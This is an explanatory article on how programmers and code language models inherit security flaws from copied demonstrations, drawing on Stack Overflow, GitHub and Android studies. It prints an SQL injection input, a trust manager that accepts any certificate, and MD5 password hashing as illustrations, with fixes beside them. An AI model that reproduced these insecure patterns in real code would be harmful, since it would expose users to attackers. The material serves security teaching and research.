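# How imitators inherit flaws from human demonstrations, as seen in copied insecure code

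## Demonstrations, imitators and insecure code

People learn many skills by imitation, in which one person does a task and another reproduces what they did. The example is called a demonstration, the person whose work it shows is the demonstrator, and the person or system that reproduces it is the imitator. Machine learning researchers use the same terms because many of their systems also learn this way. A faithful imitator picks up mistakes along with the skill. An inherited flaw is a defect that appears in the imitator's output because it was in the demonstrations.

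Computer code is convenient for studying how imitators inherit flaws, because programmers publish huge amounts of it, researchers can match a copy to its original, and many defects have exact definitions. Two different kinds of imitator also draw on the same public code. Programmers find snippets, which are short pieces of code posted as examples, and paste them into their programs. Language models are systems trained to predict text, in this case millions of files of public code, and they write new code on request.

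Copying is harder to recognise in a model's output than in a pasted snippet, because a model can reproduce a habit without reproducing the file. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Bridging Generation and Training* with two short Python functions. The first, representing training data, fetches a weather report using urllib2, a library that Python 3 no longer includes. The second, representing a model's output, fetches share prices but uses the same library. Their review of 114 papers also lists other reasons why a model may write bad code, including its architecture, the wording of the request and the way the system picks each word. Finding a flaw in a model's output therefore doesn't establish that the model inherited it from its training data.

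### One lookup, written two ways

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. The code containing it may work well for everyone else, which is why such defects persist and spread. The standard example is a database lookup.

Suppose a website keeps its users in a table, and a program has to fetch the row for whatever name a visitor types. Programs usually put such requests to a database in SQL (Structured Query Language), where a request is a line of text. The obvious way to write the lookup in Python is to paste the name into that text:

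```python
def find_user(con, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return con.execute(query).fetchall()
```

If the visitor types `alice`, the query ends in `name = 'alice'` and the database returns Alice's row. The single quotation marks show where the name starts and stops. But a visitor can type quotation marks as well. Here is what the database receives when somebody enters `tom' OR '1'='1` as a name:

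```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the name early, and everything after it becomes part of the instruction. The database now looks for rows where the name is tom or where 1 equals 1, which is always true, so it returns every user in the table. This is called SQL injection, and attackers can use it to destroy data as well as read it. On a server that accepts several statements at once, an attacker can type a name, a semicolon and a command that deletes the table.

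The second version differs by a few characters:

```python
def find_user(con, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return con.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a parameter placeholder. The program passes the query and the name separately, so the database never reads the name as part of the instruction. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, explains in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* that the database searches for a user whose name is literally the whole hostile string, including the quotation marks. Presumably no such user exists, and the search returns nothing. The Python documentation shows both styles for the language's built-in database module and labels the pasted one "Never do this -- insecure!"

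Now consider how a programmer would normally check this function. With a table that holds Alice and a few others, a reasonable test looks like this:

```python
assert find_user(con, "alice") == [("alice", "alice@example.org")]
assert find_user(con, "nobody") == []
```

Both versions pass. People usually judge functional correctness, or whether code does what was asked, by running tests, and by that measure the two versions are equal. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the SQL injection entry in a catalogue run by this American non-profit, states that a pasted query behaves correctly only if the input contains no single quotation mark. Ordinary test names don't contain one.

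Some real names contain apostrophes. A tester who happened to try `O'Reilly` would get a database error from the first version, and might find the vulnerability without thinking about attackers. Deleting apostrophes from names before the lookup may lower the risk of injection, but, as MITRE points out using the same surname, the program then records the wrong name. The placeholder avoids this trade-off because it handles both `O'Reilly` and the attacker's input correctly, though not every vulnerability is so easy to fix.

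### Naming the flaw and finding it

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue security researchers use to identify the same type of mistake in different programs. Its sister list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual vulnerabilities in specific products, and CWE describes the types of mistakes behind them. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, an important forerunner of CWE sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into roughly 290 types, and the first public draft of CWE followed in March 2006. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* contains 956 weaknesses.

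SQL injection, listed as CWE-89, ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), even though its fix is well known. The ranking is based on 39,080 CVE records, and only cross-site scripting (slipping hostile script into a web page) placed higher. Programmers appear to keep making this mistake separately. MITRE notes in *New to CWE* that developers with very different coding practices can all introduce the same types of weakness. When many demonstrators make the same mistake, it is a shared error, unlike independent errors, which differ from person to person. Attackers benefit from shared errors. In 2008, according to MITRE, someone compromised a large number of web servers with a single injection string that worked against many different programs.

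To look for such weaknesses in thousands of programs, researchers mostly use static analysers, which search code for defects without running it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes an injection as code that reads an input, fails to check it properly, inserts it into a query string and sends that string to the database. A good analyser marks the visitor's input as untrusted, tracks it from one variable to the next, and raises a warning if it reaches the database call as part of the query. Cruder tools just search for suspicious patterns, such as a plus sign next to an SQL command. Vendors can declare which weaknesses their tools cover by CWE number, which makes it easier to compare the tools' results.

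Analysers can flag safe code and miss real vulnerabilities. OWASP gives the example of a program that inserts a sort order into its query, choosing the word for ascending or descending itself. The visitor supplies none of the text, so there is nothing to inject, but a crude tool will still flag the line. Other tools lose track of a value when it passes through a separate file or an unfamiliar library, and so miss a real vulnerability. A study that counts vulnerabilities with an analyser is therefore counting warnings, and the count's reliability depends on the tool and on whether anyone checked a sample by hand.

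### Where the demonstrations come from

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer website for programmers, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched in September 2008. Users describe a problem and others reply, often with a snippet of code that solves it. Readers vote the replies up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. The posts stay public, so other people can find the same snippet through a search engine years later. The site's licence lets people reuse the code if they credit the author and share adaptations under the same terms. Stack Overflow is the largest site in the Stack Exchange network, whose name often appears in descriptions of training data. Researchers have traced insecure snippets from Stack Overflow into published apps and other software.

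GitHub is a website where programmers store and share projects. Each project is kept in a repository, a folder that also records the history of changes to its files. Anyone can read a public repository, or copy it and develop the copy separately. The code varies enormously in quality, from software that millions of people depend on to homework, abandoned experiments and demos that were never meant for real users. A pasted query may do no harm in a classroom exercise with invented names, but usually nothing in the file shows that it was written for one.

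Model developers collect training data from public sources such as GitHub and Stack Exchange. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey from Beihang University, Alibaba, ByteDance and many other institutions, describes the main open collections. The Pile, an early collection, combined code from GitHub with text from Stack Exchange. The first version of The Stack took code in 358 programming languages from GitHub repositories whose licences permit redistribution. The second covers more than 600 languages and contains about 900 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Public code also contains many duplicates. The makers of CodeParrot, a collection of Python code, discarded nearly 70% of their raw data when they removed them. One demonstration can therefore enter a raw collection many times, and a developer who doesn't remove the copies gives it extra weight.

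### How developers make a code model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers start with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. They show it token after token of existing text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Written out, it estimates

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t),$$

the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of about 0.69; had it given one in a hundred, the loss would be about 4.6. Many code models also practise on a variant, fill-in-the-middle, in which they see the beginning and end of a file and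 predict the missing part. That is useful for a programmer whose cursor is halfway down the page.

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict a demonstrator's next action, which here is the next token of code. The right token is the one the demonstrator wrote. An author who reaches the value of the name in the lookup might close the string and paste the name in, or might write a question mark. Either way, the loss falls when the model predicts what the author wrote, and the formula contains no term for security.

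Pretraining produces a model that continues any kind of text, including requests for help. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of inputs and good outputs, such as an instruction to look up a user and a function that does so. These pairs are also demonstrations, but they are far fewer and more carefully chosen than those in pretraining. The loss is calculated in much the same way, so the model is still trained to copy any insecure answer among the pairs.

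In the last stage, the model now produces its own attempts and something else scores them. Preference training uses comparisons between a better and a worse output. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The code model then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For code, developers can also run the attempt and reward it for passing tests. The model no longer has to copy any particular demonstrator, but the outcome depends on what the score measures. If the score came only from the two-line test for the lookup above, both versions would get full marks.

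*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists how 23 code models up to 2025 were trained. All 23 had supervised fine-tuning, but only six, most of them among the later models, had reinforcement learning. Results from older models may therefore come from systems closer to pure imitators than the ones programmers use today.

### Accidents, and what to do about them

The programmer who pasted a name into a query was probably in a hurry, or had learned the habit from someone else's example. Such accidents differ from vulnerabilities that an attacker plants in public code for others to copy, because the attacker can study the defences and adapt.

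Accidental flaws raise two questions. The first is how a flaw gets from the demonstrator's code into the imitator's, and how much of the insecure code that models still write was inherited this way. The second is how to reduce this inheritance while preserving the imitator's ability to write working code. The second question is hard because avoiding flaws can also make a model less useful. For example, a model that refused to write database lookups would never introduce an SQL injection vulnerability, but it would be useless to programmers.

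## What counts as a flaw in a demonstration

A demonstration contains a flaw if it departs from what the demonstrator, or the person who later uses the code, would want if they understood what the code does and what an attacker could do with it. Suppose a programmer pastes a visitor's name into a database query to fetch one user's row. They would almost certainly change the code if they saw an input that makes the query return the whole table, so the query is a flaw even though they wrote it deliberately.

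Other code looks just as bad but isn't a mistake. A programmer may choose a weak method because the system at the other end accepts nothing stronger. A teacher may leave out a safety check to keep an example short, or write vulnerable code for students to attack. A function may be safe only in its original program, where the surrounding code never passes it a dangerous value. The definition includes the later user because such code can suit its author and still harm someone who copies it.

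Programmers often have such reasons, or believe they do. In *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020) ran a static analyser on 489 Java projects that use the language's cryptography library, and it reported at least one misuse in 487 of them. The researchers contacted the maintainers of 216 projects, and 140 responded. In 46 cases the maintainers replied that the code had nothing to do with security, and they agreed to fix it in only seven. One explained that the project was for teaching and "intentionally contains some vulnerable examples". Another used an outdated method because a remote server required it. Reviewers who checked 1,280 of the analyser's results by hand rejected only 6%, so it had mostly applied its rules correctly, but the rules didn't depend on what the code was for. The maintainers weren't reliable judges either, since 32 of them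 asked for an explanation of the problem.

### The same code in different settings

MD5 is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint. Researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) contrasts two Python functions that use MD5. One computes a checksum to detect file changes, which may be harmless. The other stores passwords as MD5 fingerprints, which is a serious flaw because anyone who steals the list can test guesses against it very quickly. In *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022), Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues studied 936 Java applications and checked a random sample of warnings by hand. About a quarter of the warnings about Java's hashing class concerned code with no security purpose.

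Whether MD5 is harmless in a cache key depends on who controls the input, and somebody has to check that. A program may save a result under the MD5 fingerprint of the request. Accidental clashes between fingerprints are too rare to matter, but an attacker who can choose the requests may be able to create one deliberately, so that the program confuses two entries. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) cites the web framework Beego, whose use of MD5 for cache keys now has its own entry in the CVE list of vulnerabilities.

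Researchers who label thousands of snippets need rules for such cases. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, wrote a detailed set for Android code. Two reviewers applied them to 1,360 snippets from Stack Overflow answers, with a third to settle conflicts, and labelled 420 insecure. Several of the rules depend on more than the name of the method:

| Code | Secure | Insecure |
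|---|---|---|
| AES encryption in CBC mode | Outside a client/server setting | Between a client and a server |
| RSA encryption with PKCS1 padding | Outside a client/server setting | Between a client and a server |
| Seeding a random number generator by hand | After it has already produced some bytes | Before that, with a fixed value |
| Deriving a key from a password | At least 1,000 iterations | Fewer than 1,000 |
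| TLS, which encrypts web connections | Version 1.1 or later | Earlier versions |

AES in CBC mode appears in both columns because one attack on it works against some programs and not others. AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and the program fills up the last block with padding. If a server decrypts messages from strangers and reveals whether the padding was valid, perhaps through an error message, an attacker can send thousands of altered messages and work out the secret text from the replies. A phone that encrypts its own notes gives an attacker no such replies. The encryption call can be identical in both programs, and a five-line snippet rarely shows which one it came from.

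Fischer and colleagues applied the label "insecure" conservatively. They called a snippet secure if its security depended on a value that the developer still had to supply, or if it showed poor practice that an attacker couldn't easily exploit. They also judged 342 snippets irrelevant to security, such as hashes for managing data, and labeled these secure. "Secure" in their data therefore means "not obviously insecure", and a model trained on such code could still learn practices that are unsafe elsewhere.

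Some developers accept that their code is vulnerable and keep it anyway. For *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019), Verdi, Sami and colleagues reported 174 problems to GitHub projects that had reused vulnerable snippets. Only 15 developers answered, so the replies may not be typical. None disputed the vulnerability and two had fixed it, but eight kept the code because, they said, it would never be exposed online. They chose this deliberately, so by the definition above their own use isn't flawed if they are right about the exposure. But people who copy the code rarely see the developer's reason, and Verdi and colleagues call the assumption dangerous because others can reuse any component.

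Code that was sound when it was written can also become flawed later. The 2017 rules accept TLS 1.1, but the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, retired that version in 2021. A programmer who chose it in 2012 may have followed the best advice available, but someone who copies the same line today introduces a weakness. A demonstration should therefore be labeled sound or flawed for a particular date as well as a particular setting, and for an imitator the relevant date is when the new code will run.

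### How far experts agree

Even trained people disagree about which snippets are vulnerable. In a study by Verdi and colleagues, three reviewers trained in secure C++ examined 2,056 distinct snippets. Before they discussed their verdicts, their agreement was 0.26 as measured by Fleiss' kappa.

Kappa measures how far reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

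Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of reviewers, and $P_e$ is the rate expected if they assigned the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers, and Fleiss' kappa allows more.

The correction for chance matters because most snippets aren't vulnerable. If two reviewers each flagged one snippet in ten at random, they would agree on 82% of snippets ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), mostly because both passed the same ones. With the same flagging rate and a kappa of 0.26, they would agree on about 87%, but each would have flagged only about one in three of the snippets the other flagged.

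A professor of software security then led a discussion with 12 graduate students, who settled the cases by majority vote. The whole review took 868 hours and identified 99 vulnerable snippets. The reviewers' most common label was "bad coding practices", which Verdi and colleagues describe as code that isn't vulnerable in itself but suggests carelessness. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether careless code was also vulnerable. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a study of whether software matches its written specification, reports similar disagreement. Its five reviewers had a kappa of 0.13 when judging whether reported defects were genuine, and some had different views of what the specification should include.

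Reviewers seem to agree more when they have clearer instructions and more information. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), three security experts reviewed 300 snippets using a fixed checklist and reached a kappa of 0.791. Agreement was 94.2% for injection flaws, which have a recognisable form, but 78.1% for path traversal, where a visitor's file name leads outside the intended folder. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two researchers judged 300 C functions while consulting the relevant security patches. They agreed on 82% of the functions, a kappa of 0.64. These kappas come from different kinds of code with different shares of vulnerable examples, so they don't isolate the effect of a checklist or a patch.

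Risse and colleagues also checked whether each function alone contained enough information to tell if it was vulnerable. For all 151 functions they judged truly vulnerable, the answer depended on code or conditions outside the function. One function divides by a number its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero, but its code doesn't show whether any caller can supply zero. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and, for 82 of them, could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. The sample was mainly C code, and outside context may matter less often for mistakes as visible as a pasted query.

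All this limits what we can conclude from an automatic label. Developers usually judge a labelling tool by comparing it with human verdicts, but when experts disagree, the tool can match one and contradict another. A vote among the experts gives developers a single answer to aim for but hides how close the decision was. A tool that reads only the snippet also lacks facts that the experts needed, and automatic filters make errors even on clear cases.

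### Can behaviour reveal a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never be enough to infer what people want. If they are right, a computer can't replace reviewers by working out from people's code what they wanted. Their argument has five steps.

1. What people do depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. A reward function, $R$, represents the wants. A planner, $p$, represents the rest, including habits, biases and slips.
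2. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, $\pi$. To be generous, assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that further observation adds nothing.
3. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.
4. For every possible $R$ there is a planner that satisfies this equation, namely one that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$.
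5. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. A mistake is an action that serves a person's wants badly, so behaviour alone can't identify the mistakes either.

The database lookup makes a small worked case. A programmer can paste the name into the query or use a placeholder, and always pastes:

```python
ACTIONS = ["paste", "placeholder"]

def rational(reward):   # takes the best action
    return max(ACTIONS, key=reward.get)

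def perverse(reward):   # takes the worst action
    return min(ACTIONS, key=reward.get)

def habitual(reward):   # ignores the reward
    return "paste"

likes_pasting = {"paste": 1, "placeholder": 0}
wants_safety  = {"paste": 0, "placeholder": 1}

rational(likes_pasting)   # "paste"
habitual(wants_safety)    # "paste"
perverse(wants_safety)    # "paste"
```

In the first explanation, the programmer wanted to paste names into queries. In the second, which most people would find plausible, the programmer wants safe code but has a bad habit. The third is absurd but fits the observations equally well. An assistant that accepted the first explanation would keep pasting names into queries, while one that accepted the second would switch to placeholders.

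Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as Occam's razor recommends, is not enough to identify what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The silly explanations, "always does this, wants nothing" and "wants to do exactly this", each require only the policy and one more line. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to include when people forget, how strong their habits are and what they care about, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and the length about the same, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's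 real wants from their exact opposite. These results assume a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, which don't come from observation alone. The words "on reflection" in the definition of a flaw add one such assumption, that informed second thoughts count for more than what someone typed in a hurry. The low kappa among Verdi's reviewers suggests that even specialists only partly share these assumptions.

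### Replies and further evidence

Researchers have responded mainly by adding assumptions about human error. A common one is that people choose better actions more often but err at random, with the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $\beta$ reflects how reliable they are. This works when errors are independent and scattered. Suppose, though, that four programmers in five paste the name. The formula then implies

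$$R(\text{paste}) - R(\text{placeholder}) = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta} > 0,$$

so it treats a shared error as a preference for pasting. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and tries to learn the bias itself from a person's behaviour across many tasks. To do this it needs further assumptions, for example that the person is close to rational.

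*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, and keeps only the reward functions consistent with every limit. Adding demonstrators can only narrow this set. If the limits are accurate and the behaviour is varied enough, it approaches the set of reward functions that would make the best behaviour optimal. But somebody has to supply the limits, and a reward function that values all actions equally always remains in the set, so the method adds further conditions to avoid choosing it. Asking people to compare two outputs can also settle points that demonstrations leave open, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proposes for robots.

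Evidence about a person's reasoning can also help show whether an action was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. If she calculated her odds from the cards, she presumably wants to win money. If she called because her opponent's manner convinced her she would lose, she presumably wants to flatter him by letting him win. Comments in code sometimes offer similar evidence. In one project in the Java study, a programmer had noted beside an outdated hash function that it served only to fingerprint a folder's contents. Writing a comment is also behaviour, so it helps only if we assume that programmers mean what they write, but that assumption is much easier to accept than a complete theory of human error.

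Later patches are even more useful because they record what someone wanted after learning about a problem. Several widely used datasets label a function vulnerable if programmers changed it in a security patch, but the label is often wrong. Risse and colleagues checked 100 such functions from each of three datasets and found that only 39, 47 and 65 were vulnerable. Fixing one function may require small changes to every function that calls it, and the datasets label those callers vulnerable too.

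In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested the labels by having language-model agents rebuild old programs and try to trigger each vulnerability before and after its patch. Of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable, they confirmed 57.2%, corrected the labels of 19.0% and couldn't decide on 22.3%. About a tenth of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a non-vulnerable label, usually in another dataset.

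The absence of a patch is weaker evidence about whether code is flawed than a patch is. Fifteen of the maintainers who answered Hazhirpasand and colleagues had stopped maintaining their projects, and an insecure snippet can stay online for years before anyone notices the problem.

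## How people copied insecure snippets into software

Researchers look for copied code with clone detection, an automatic search for identical or nearly identical code. They collect snippets from Stack Overflow, decide which are insecure, and search finished software for matches. A match shows only that two pieces of code are alike, so researchers need other evidence, such as dates or a link to the original in the file, to conclude that one programmer copied from another.

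### One snippet in 180,000 apps

Fischer and colleagues searched 1,305,820 free Android apps, downloaded from Google Play between October 2015 and May 2016, for code copied from Stack Overflow. They started with every Android post on the site up to March 2016 and kept the 3,834 distinct snippets that used a security library. A classifier trained on their hand-labelled examples marked 1,161 of these as insecure. In the best round of testing, it correctly identified 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged seven of 188 secure ones.

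Developers publish apps in compiled form, so the researchers couldn't simply compare text. They converted apps and snippets into a common format and built a graph for each method (a named block of code) showing which instructions use which data. A snippet matched an app if the graphs were at least 91% similar and the app's method also contained all the snippet's constants and security calls. The search could therefore recognise a copy with reordered lines, but not one with a different encryption key.

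It found an insecure snippet in 196,403 apps, or 15% of the total. One snippet appeared in 180,388 of them. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the total.

The dominant snippet disables part of the TLS protection for web connections. When an app connects to a server, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and a piece of code called a trust manager decides whether to accept it. An insecure trust manager typically looks like this:

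```java
new X509TrustManager() {
    public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String t) { }
    public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String t) { }
    public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() { return null; }
}
```

The second method is supposed to raise an error if something is wrong with the server's certificate. Here it is empty, so the app accepts any certificate. An attacker on the same wireless network can pose as the user's bank and read what the app sends. Until that happens, the app works normally. Every custom trust manager in the hand-labelled snippets was empty in this way.

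Results for other kinds of security code were much less lopsided:

| Purpose of the code | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| TLS connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 114 | 698 |
| Hashing | 14 | 4,012 |

The TLS row probably exaggerates the imbalance. Fischer and colleagues matched empty trust managers by the names of their methods, because an empty method has no instructions, constants or calls to compare. Secure TLS code had to pass the full test, which is much harder. The count of apps may also overstate how many people copied code, because a single library with an insecure trust manager would put it into every app built with that library.

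### Which way did the code travel?

Java fixes the names of those three methods, so two programmers who both decide to skip the certificate check will write nearly the same code, even if they have never seen each other's work. They would share the error without either having copied it, but a compiled app looks the same whether its author copied the empty methods or wrote them independently.

Most of the matches were also to code in questions. Of the apps with any security-related match, 198,347 matched a snippet in a question and 40,786 matched one in an answer; some matched both. People usually post code in a question because they already have it and it doesn't work, so some of it may come from the apps in the sample, or from a tutorial that the app's developer had also read. Developers can still copy code from a question, especially if it works apart from the problem described.

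Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the Stack Overflow snippets and the matching app code could both come from a third source. They think Stack Overflow is the more likely origin because it was the most popular site of its kind, and because snippets on heavily viewed pages turned up in more apps. The link with views is suggestive, but a common programming problem would also lead to both a heavily viewed page and a lot of similar code.

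A GitHub project's history shows when code was added, which a compiled app doesn't record, so researchers can check whether a Stack Overflow snippet is older than the code it matches. Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, compared snippets with 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They excluded 17,694 of 102,236 matching stretches of code, or about 17%, because every matching snippet was newer than the code, so the code can't have been copied from those posts. The remaining 83% are consistent with copying from Stack Overflow, though a common source could still explain some of them.

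Duplicates on Stack Overflow also make it hard to tell which snippet a programmer copied. An average matching stretch of code resembled about three different snippets, and one in Python resembled 68. To choose among them, Jallow and colleagues preferred closer matches, then answers over questions, then more popular posts. They tested these rules on 315 stretches of code from files that credited a Stack Overflow answer. With the credits hidden, the rules picked a credited answer 304 times. This result is reassuring, but it covers only programmers who credit their sources, and most don't.

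### C++ code with a link to its source

Verdi and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by studying only C++ answers that at least one GitHub file linked to, so somebody working on the file had probably seen the answer. Only 1,770 of more than a million C++ answers qualified. These answers, including their old versions, contained 72,483 pieces of C++ code. Removing exact duplicates left the 2,056 snippets whose review the previous section described.

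The 99 vulnerable snippets are 0.14% of the larger number and almost 5% of the smaller. The second percentage is more informative about the code, because the larger number counts the same text repeatedly. The summary of the paper's first version reports "69 vulnerable code snippets", but 69 is the number of answers that contained them. One answer can include several snippets, or several versions of the same one.

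In their detailed results, Verdi and colleagues report 2,859 links from GitHub files to the 69 answers. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the vulnerable snippets were reused in 2,859 GitHub projects, and Jallow and colleagues later repeated this. But a programmer might link to an answer after copying a different snippet from it, after fixing the code, or just because the explanation was useful.

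The researchers searched for telltale strings from each snippet to see which files contained the vulnerable code, and found 287 candidates. They checked the method by hand on 296 files, and it was right 79% of the time. More than half of the links, 1,539, led to answers with a loop that might never end, but the search detected that flaw in only four files. For another flaw, a failure to neutralise special characters in the input, it detected 141 cases from 151 links. A file can evidently cite an answer without inheriting its flaw, although the search may also have missed copies that someone had rewritten.

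One of the vulnerable answers, which more than 174,000 people had viewed, shows how such a flaw survives. Its function generates a random string of letters and digits. It fills the number of positions the caller asks for, then writes a zero to mark the end of the string, as C requires. If the caller reserved exactly that many positions, the zero overwrites whatever comes right after them, usually with no visible effect. An earlier version also sometimes picked, by mistake, the hidden zero at the end of its own list of characters, which cut the random string short. With 62 letters and digits plus the zero, this would happen about once in every 63 characters, so someone checking a few short strings could easily miss it.

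Of the 287 files, 253 were still vulnerable when the researchers looked and 34 had been fixed. Few project owners replied to the warnings mentioned in the previous section, and only two reported a fix. Some may never have read the message, which a script posted.

### Corrections that don't reach the copies

Stack Overflow users edit old posts, so a snippet can improve after someone has copied it. Jallow and colleagues studied whether the copies improved too. They compared GitHub projects with about 1.5 million snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript, each at least ten lines long and edited at least once. The comparison took around 17 weeks on four large servers.

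The projects contained 4,755 versions of these snippets, of which 2,405 were out of date. The outdated versions appeared in 2,109 projects, nearly one in five of those examined. The researchers found no project that had later adopted a newer version from Stack Overflow. They had left out snippets that nobody ever edited, which can't be out of date, so the outdated share of all copied snippets is lower than the roughly half found here.

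Most edits had nothing to do with security. The researchers searched the comments and edit notes for relevant words, then reviewed the results by hand, and found 26 posts with corrections that 43 projects lacked. Of those projects, 38 lacked a fix for a weakness with a CWE number; some lacked ordinary bug fixes instead or as well. The search could find only problems that someone had mentioned, so a snippet counted as secure if no one noticed its vulnerability or someone fixed it without mentioning it.

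The Apache Lucene-Solr project, widely used search software, contained one of these snippets. In August 2009 a Stack Overflow user explained how to print XML, a text format for structured data, with tidy indentation in Java. The answer reached its third version in February 2011, and a developer added that version's code to Lucene-Solr on 25 January 2012. Almost ten years after the third version appeared, a commenter pointed out that it allowed XML external entity injection. An XML document can contain a reference that makes the program reading it fetch another file, so an attacker who supplies the document can point the reference to a private file on the server. An edit to the answer added the necessary protection in March 2021, but Lucene-Solr still had the old version when the researchers examined it.

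That warning did not yet exist in 2012. Jallow and colleagues reconstructed 29 such histories in which a security comment eventually appeared. In 17 of them, the code entered the project before the warning appeared, by an average of 1,060 days (nearly three years) and a median of 815 days. With so few cases, the average is uncertain by about 500 days either way.

In the other 12 cases, the warning had been on the page for an average of 495 days when the code entered the project. Perhaps the programmers didn't read the comments, or took the snippet from an older copy somewhere else. Fischer and colleagues also found that Android snippets with security warnings appeared in more apps than snippets without them. The empty trust manager had warnings beneath it too. Popular posts probably attract both more warnings and more copying, so the Android finding doesn't mean that warnings encourage copying.

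Even a good warning in a comment may not lead anyone to fix the snippet. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, used a language classifier to find 3.1 million posts with comments about security. Only 98,139 of them also had an edit whose note mentioned security. The actual number of corrections must be higher, because most edits have no note.

Most project owners responded when they were told directly. Jallow and colleagues sent 51 notices to the 43 projects. For vulnerabilities, they wrote to security mailing lists or to the main contributor. Thirty-three projects fixed their code, three answered that they were no longer maintained, and seven didn't reply. Verdi and colleagues had far less success. The projects Jallow and colleagues contacted were popular and mostly active, and a personal message about a confirmed problem is harder to ignore than an automatic one.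 The number of fixes suggests that many owners hadn't known about the problems.

### A few snippets with thousands of copies

A few snippets accounted for a large share of the copies in both the GitHub and Android studies. In the GitHub study, the average outdated snippet appeared about 17 times, but one appeared 9,592 times and another 5,662. These two make up roughly 40% of the 38,623 places where the researchers found outdated code. Among the Android snippets that Fischer and colleagues labelled secure, one with no security purpose appeared in 408,011 apps.

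Search engines probably contribute to this. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) reports that most developers begin looking for example code on Google. People with the same problem are therefore likely to land on the same few pages. Flawed code may also spread when users fork a project, which means copying it to develop separately. Users had forked the 43 projects with missing fixes an average of 1,085 times each, though the study that counted the forks didn't check whether they still contained the flawed code.

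The 15% figure from Fischer and colleagues depends heavily on one snippet. If they had labelled it differently, or matched it more strictly, the figure could have fallen to 3.4%. The label is hard to dispute, since an app that accepts every certificate has no real protection against an impostor. But because one snippet can account for so many apps, the number of affected apps is a poor measure of how many different mistakes people copy, and the number of insecure snippets is a poor measure of how much software is at risk.

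Correcting a few pages could also protect many future readers, but software that already contains the insecure code would stay as it is unless someone notified its owners.

### Repeating the studies on newer data

Snippets on Stack Overflow change, so a study of the site describes it as it was on a particular date. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six earlier studies with newer data and got clearly different results for four. They focused on the code on Stack Overflow and did not revisit the original studies' questions about its reuse on GitHub.

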